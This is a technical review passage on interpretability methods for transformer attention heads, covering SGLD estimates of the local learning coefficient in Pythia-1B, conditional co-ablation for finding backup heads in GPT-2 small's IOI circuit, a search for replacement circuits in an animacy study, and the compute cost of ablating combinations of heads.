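The results above come from very small weight changes. Most published LLC estimates use SGLD, so Ji and colleagues also ran it on every component, with a very weak pull towards the trained weights (γ = 0.012 for a head). Where they measured the movement, the distance between the weights' starting and final positions was typically nearly five times the weights' usual size.

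At each step, the random noise was about 100,000 times as large as the push from the loss. When the sampler moved all the weights of the final model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampler was exploring models that had lost almost everything they had learned.

With the library's standard settings, the sampler instead partly fine-tuned the model on the small set of strings, so the sampled weights often had a lower loss than the trained ones. This made the LLC estimate negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a true LLC cannot be negative.

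Through training, the SGLD scores correlated with the quartic coefficient (0.50), which describes how the loss departs from a parabola as the weights move further away, but not with the Fisher trace (−0.07) or gain Fisher (−0.02). The quartic coefficient changed in nearly the same way in every component and did not rise with a component's ablation effect. An SGLD curve for a head in Pythia-1B may therefore reflect a trend across the model more than changes specific to that head.

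The SGLD scores did rise as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures tracked well. All eight layer 0 heads also ranked in the top 23 components by the final checkpoint, but by then ablating them separately had a clear effect too. Earlier, when the separate effects were small, the heads' SGLD scores had been near their lowest.

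### What this means for earlier rLLC results

The two-layer model does not necessarily have the same problem. George Wang and colleagues used a much stronger pull (γ = 200) and a larger step size (0.001), so the pull balances the noise within a few dozen steps. An unconstrained weight would then have a spread of about 0.07, which is several times the typical weight in Pythia-1B, but weights tend to be larger in narrower models. A single head of Pythia-1B also has 2.1 million weights, compared with about 3 million in the whole two-layer model, so noise added to one head can do damage in far more directions in Pythia-1B.

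Their rLLCs also gave results that a model-wide trend could not have produced, such as separating induction heads from multigram heads. The critique is a more serious problem for interpreting the scores, because without knowing how much the sampler changed the model's predictions, we cannot assume that an rLLC describes the immediate surroundings of the trained weights or that measuring it avoids triggering self-repair.

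Other checks on SGLD do not settle this. Carroll and colleagues chose a step size from a range over which their estimate stayed nearly constant. That makes the estimate less arbitrary, but the estimate could stay constant even while the weights move a long way, especially since the pull on the weights was as weak as in Ji and colleagues' runs. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied the strength of the pull on a single trained model and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of that strength. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings. How much bias the step size introduces is still an open problem, according to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

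George Wang and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the critique. Jesse Hoogland, who co-wrote the rLLC study, had already examined the accuracy of such samplers in *From Global to Local* (2025). In simple linear networks whose true LLC is known, SGLD underestimated the LLC at more degenerate weight settings, which have more free directions. The LLC should add the most information beyond the Fisher trace at these settings.

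More recently, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used a step size of 0.0000001 on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in *Patterning in Practice*. This is a hundredth of the smaller standard step size that Ji and colleagues tested, so noise would move the weights only a tenth as far after the same number of updates. But *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that with a very small step size, the sampler may barely leave its starting point, and the estimate is then close to zero whatever the true LLC is.

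## Removing heads together to expose hidden backups

Removing heads together can show whether one head compensates for the loss of another, which scoring one head at a time, by ablation or from its weights, cannot. In the earlier example, the damage from removing the backup B grows from 0.3 with head A in place to 1.7 once A is gone, an increase of 1.4. The damage from removing A grows from 0.6 with B in place to 2.0 once B is gone, also an increase of 1.4. Because the increase is the same in either order, the test works for a main head as well as for a backup. Removing an idle head does no damage, whether or not the other head is in place.

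The difficulty is knowing which other heads to remove.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this comparison into a search method. The researcher supplies the main heads for a task, called the primary set, and the method ranks every other head by how much its ablation effect grows once the primary set is removed.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits and probabilities.
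2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the entire primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate and record the further change.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The size of a change is

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is equal for all tokens, since this would not affect the predictions. The formula covers the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to specify the right answer.

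Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 and the heads affect only the logit for that token. A change of v in that logit then has a size of 0.25v².

| Head | Change in Mary's logit when removed alone | Change when removed after A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the backup | −0.3 | −1.7 | 0.70 |
| C, which works independently of A | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| An idle head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
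| A counterweight that subtracts 1.4 while A is active | +1.4 | 0 | −0.49 |

C scores zero despite its importance, because the score measures only growth. The counterweight is a more serious problem, because it restores 1.4 when A is removed, as much as B does, but gets the lowest score because its effect shrinks. The method can find heads that start helping more, but it will tend to miss those that only stop opposing the answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

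When the primary set contains several heads, a candidate may interact with each of them separately or with several at once. With three primary heads, there are seven such interactions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of these interactions, so they don't need to be measured individually.

### Finding the documented backups

The researchers tested the method on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. The other 141 heads were candidates, including the eight documented backups, which the method should rank near the top.

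They measured success by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5. Here, 8 backups and 133 other heads make 1,064 comparisons, so an AUC of 0.94 means that the backup ranks higher in about 1,000 of them.

| What the ranking uses | AUC |
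|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | 0.76 |
| Growth between the two ablation effects | 0.94 |

Measuring the heads' effects in the damaged model helps find backups, but subtracting their effects in the intact model helps more, because many heads with a large effect after the knockout already had one before it. The same subtraction raised one of the gradient-based scores to 0.94, so comparing the two states seems to matter more than which score is used.

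The 0.60 is partly due to zero ablation. With mean ablation, ranking heads by their separate effects reached 0.75, while the conditional score reached 0.97. Single ablation is therefore better at finding backups than the main result suggests, though still clearly worse than the conditional score.

AUC can also make a ranking look better than it is when there are few heads to find. Only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight places, and six were in the top 20. All eight are in the last three layers, so ranking every head in those layers above every earlier head, in otherwise random order, would give an average AUC of about 0.91. When only heads in the last three layers are ranked, the conditional score still has an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for single ablation, so it does much more than favour late heads.

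The benchmark is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. To address this, the researchers built a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name, have weights suited to copying it, and contribute little to the answer in the intact model. This gave five heads, including three documented backups. The conditional score ranked them with an AUC of 0.98, while single ablation reached only 0.44. The high conditional score is more informative than the low single-ablation score, because choosing heads for their weak contributions almost guarantees that single ablation will do poorly.

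### Checking that the right removal matters

Removing any important heads might disturb the model enough to make late heads more influential. The researchers therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using each of these 16 as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69, and removing induction heads gave 0.36. The growth of the documented backups therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

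The method performs better when the primary set is missing heads than when it includes unrelated ones. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced it to 0.74.

Rescaling by the final LayerNorm does not explain the result either. When the researchers held the scale of every LayerNorm at its value in the intact model, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth. Other heads lost a larger share of theirs, which raised the AUC to 0.98.

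The response was also gradual. When the researchers reduced the name movers' output by 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the average loss from ablating a backup was 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These figures lie almost on a straight line and start above zero. This pattern fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues, in which later components already respond to the name movers in the intact model, better than it fits the description of the backups as dormant in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Averages over heads and prompts can still hide abrupt switches in individual cases, and the two studies disagree about head 10.6. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the knockout, but it showed no measurable response in the dose experiment. The results may differ because the experiments removed the name movers' signal in different ways.

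### Whether the recovered heads carry the repair

A head's ablation effect can grow without the head doing much to repair the loss, so the researchers tested whether the heads they had found were responsible for the repair. They removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. The recovered heads clearly do some of the repair, and they include some that are not on the documented list.

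A larger loss in this test doesn't mean a better set of backups. Ranking heads by the growth in their direct contribution to the right name produced a loss of 1.62, but the selected heads repeatedly included 10.7, a negative name mover. Holding 10.7 fixed preserves its negative contribution to the right name, which adds to the loss even though 10.7 is not a backup.

Joint ablation gives clearer evidence that the documented backups matter.

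| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backup heads lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are in place and by 1.02 when the name movers have also been removed. Because these effects are measured in logits, the larger drop cannot come from a loss that levels off. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference of 2.57 remains, so other parts of the model also contribute to predicting the right name.

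The researchers also ablated the name movers together with either the documented backups or the eight heads that their method ranked highest, and compared the results. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, although the researchers describe the results as closely matched. Replacing the highest-ranked heads with random ones increased the gap only slightly, to 1.24. The agreement was better for the full set of predicted probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads. The method therefore finds part of the backup group and some other heads.

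### Results beyond IOI

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so the researchers could not compute an AUC elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they instead compared each head's conditional score with its share of the repair, which they measured by holding that head fixed after the removal. They tested four primary sets on three kinds of prompt each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged 0.12, which is too weak to identify which head performs a repair. It was about 0.20 for the name movers and the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens.

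They also tested eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families on repeated random sequences. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by the conditional score. This always did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones, by an average factor of 6.7 across the six families. Choosing the ten heads by single ablation instead gave a factor of 4.2.

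That advantage comes entirely from the Qwen model, where the factor was 22.5 for the conditional score and 3.2 for single ablation. Without Qwen, the averages are 3.6 and 4.4. Outside IOI, conditional scoring has therefore not clearly improved on removing heads one at a time, possibly because these models have several induction heads working in parallel. The effects of those heads would already be visible in the intact model, leaving less for the conditional score to reveal. The test also measures damage, which does not establish that the chosen heads are backups.

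### A search that found no replacement

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup and found almost no evidence of one. They studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". They measured a model's preference for a person by subtracting the average logit of several hundred nouns for things from that of several hundred nouns for people.

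The circuits in this study consist of connections between components, not whole heads. Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections using gradients and copied the highest-ranked ones from a run on the "inspected" sentence into a run on the "flooded" one, adding more until the circuit restored at least 85% of the difference between the two sentences. They then cut these connections and searched the rest of the model for a replacement circuit. They also ran the search after cutting only the 20 most important connections.

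| Model | Share of the difference left after cutting 20 connections | Best replacement after cutting those 20 | Best replacement after cutting the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.007% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.003% |

The second column is already strong evidence against self-repair in this setting. Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small leaves about 90% of the logit difference on IOI. Here, cutting 20 connections leaves at most 6% in any model, so a replacement circuit could be preserving very little of it. The loss was also specific to those connections, since cutting other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left at least 58% of the difference.

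But the test may have deprived any backup of the information it needs. The connection from the input to the MLP in layer 0 had one of the highest scores in these circuits. If later components get information about the verb mainly through that MLP, cutting the connection would disable both the main route and its backup. Hiding the names from GPT-2 small would likewise disable the backup name movers. The test also cut each connection by replacing its value with the one from the other sentence, so a backup that read this value would receive evidence for "flooded" and support the wrong kind of noun.

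The full circuits were also very large. The one in GPT-2 small included 109 of the 158 nodes in the researchers' graph. Most of the important components were MLPs, so the result has limited relevance to attention heads.

Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup might appear with a different measure of success or different sentences, or might be spread over too many connections for their search to find. They also say that their circuits are specific to the task and not complete or unique descriptions of the computation. The study is good evidence that some behaviours have no compact backup that takes over after this kind of removal, but it doesn't rule out backups for individual heads in these circuits.

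### Three further tests

A researcher can remove a head while holding later components fixed, so that they can't respond to the removal. In the example, removing A with B held fixed lowers the logit by 2.0 instead of 0.6, which shows that B compensates when A is removed. Removing an idle head doesn't change the logit, whether or not later components are held fixed.

This test does not reveal parallel redundancy, because a parallel head such as 9.0 has the same output whether or not it is held fixed. Holding everything fixed also makes heads that act through later heads, including the S-inhibition heads, appear to have no effect. If a researcher holds only one component fixed, others may respond more strongly and hide its contribution, as the suppressing heads seem to do in Pythia-1B.

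Restoring a head in a corrupted run is the sufficiency test from activation patching. Restoring and removing a head give opposite results in two simple kinds of circuit.

| How two heads produce an output of 1 | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 0 |

Restoring heads reveals redundancy that removal hides, where either of two heads is enough on its own, but it misses a head that works only in combination with another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites a circuit-discovery method that combines both tests to cover both cases. In the animacy study, restoring 86% of the difference in GPT-2 small took 1,342 connections, while cutting just 20 removed nearly all of it. A computation with many necessary steps would produce this pattern, since breaking one step can stop it and restarting it requires repairing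 more than one.

Restoring also underestimates a backup like B, because B is mostly inactive in the clean run. A researcher could instead copy B's output from a clean run with A ablated, where B contributes 1.7, but they would need to know that A is the head to remove.

Replacing a component's output can remove information the model needs and can also insert misleading information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls these effects deletion and spoofing. To limit spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant vector that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average. Gradient descent finds this vector, starting from the mean output.

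No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than the best constant, which optimal ablation uses, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task under those three methods therefore came from the replacement.

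If replacing a head's output with zeros damages performance but replacing it with the best constant does almost no damage, the output does not need to vary with the input. The model may still rely on the head's average output, as it seemed to do with the layer 0 heads of Pythia-1B on the bracket strings.

Optimal ablation does not prevent self-repair, because later components can still respond. It may even increase repair, since the constant that minimises the damage could also trigger a strong response from a backup. A small effect under optimal ablation is therefore no better at distinguishing a head covered by a backup from an idle one. The method would be more useful inside a conditional test, where it could reduce the chance that a head's effect grows only because of an unnatural replacement value.

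### The cost of trying every combination

Conditional co-ablation needs 283 model evaluations for the IOI test, beyond the initial intact run, because it ablates each of the 141 candidates twice and the primary set once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that scoring with 48 prompts on one GPU took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B. This assumes that someone has already identified the primary set.

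Without one, the obvious approach is to try every combination of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The times below are calculated from how long the study took to ablate every head once.

| Combinations | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama 3.1 8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Pairs | 3.5 minutes | 26 hours |
| Triples | 2.7 hours | 1 year |

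Testing every pair of heads in a small model takes little compute, and it might be enough for IOI, where removing a single name mover already exposed the backups. But if any one of three heads can do a job, removing any two of them changes nothing, so testing pairs would miss the redundancy. Testing all groups of four in GPT-2 small would take about four days, and the number of groups grows rapidly with their size. Testing more groups also increases the chance of mistaking noise for an interaction. Large models therefore need a method for choosing which heads to remove.

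One option that takes little compute is to look for heads whose outputs tend to be large on the same prompts as the name movers' outputs. This method needs only the intact model, and it ranked the documented backups with an AUC of 0.93. Within the last three layers, however, the AUC fell to 0.78, so much of its success came from ranking late heads higher. It also requires knowing the main heads in advance.

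### Could a developmental score propose candidates?

A developmental score is attractive for this purpose because it does not need a known circuit, but it cannot find every kind of backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives an example of a backup head and an irrelevant head that are equally active in the intact model. Removing either one alone, or slightly changing its output, has no effect. Once the main head is removed, only the backup matters. The example has the same form as the output a + b − ab discussed earlier, where each head's own LLC is zero, so a developmental score would give both heads a score of zero on the text in question.

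Computing the score on all the training text would avoid this if the backup also did other work. But most heads probably do some work on some text, so a high score would not narrow the search much. Looking only for unusually high scores would not fix this, because in Pythia-1B it would have missed most of the layer 0 heads at a point in training when they were highly redundant.

A developmental score may be better at proposing main heads than backups. If repair starts only after a large loss, a main head can have a high score and a small ablation effect. A researcher could select heads with this combination, remove each one in turn, and look for other heads whose ablation effects grow. For 20 such heads in Llama 3.1 8B, this would require about 20,000 paired removals and take roughly an hour, while testing every pair would take 26 hours. A wrong choice would waste some computation but not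 lead to a false conclusion, because the selected heads are only starting points for the search.

Heads that respond to similar text might also be worth testing together. In the two-layer model, susceptibilities grouped the overlapping induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, but also included previous-token heads in the group. Responding to similar text therefore does not show that one head covers for another.

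The interaction curvature that Ji and colleagues computed is the most direct developmental measure for pairs of heads, but it tracked joint ablation too weakly to be a reliable way to exclude pairs. A researcher would also have to compute it for every pair, which removes much of its advantage over ablating the pairs directly.

### What the results mean for a flagged head

The table gives the main possible outcomes when a developmental measure flags a head and a researcher then ablates it alone, after removing other heads, and on several kinds of text.

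| Result | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect when removed alone | The model depends on the head for this text, so the two methods agree | How much of the damage came from the replacement, and how much more the head contributes than the ablation shows |
| Small effect alone, but a large one after other heads are removed | Other heads were covering for it, so single ablation understated its role | Whether it is a main head, a backup or one of several parallel heads |
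| Small effect in both tests, but a large one on other text | The head does useful work elsewhere, which may explain its developmental score | Whether it also has an untested backup role on the original text |
| Small effect in every test tried | The head is more likely to be idle, or to be a quiet head whose weights training has constrained to keep its output harmless | Whether another combination of heads or another kind of text would reveal an effect |

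For the second result, the order in which the heads normally contribute helps to identify each head's role. A main head has a large direct effect in the intact model, while a backup's direct effect grows after the main head is removed. Parallel heads in the same layer keep the same outputs when one of them is removed.

The last result cannot prove that a head is idle. The head might be one of four that can each do the same job, so removing three or fewer heads would have no effect. It might also matter only for a rare pattern absent from the test prompts. Negative results are most informative when the tests remove the heads most likely to do the same job and use the text on which the developmental score was high.
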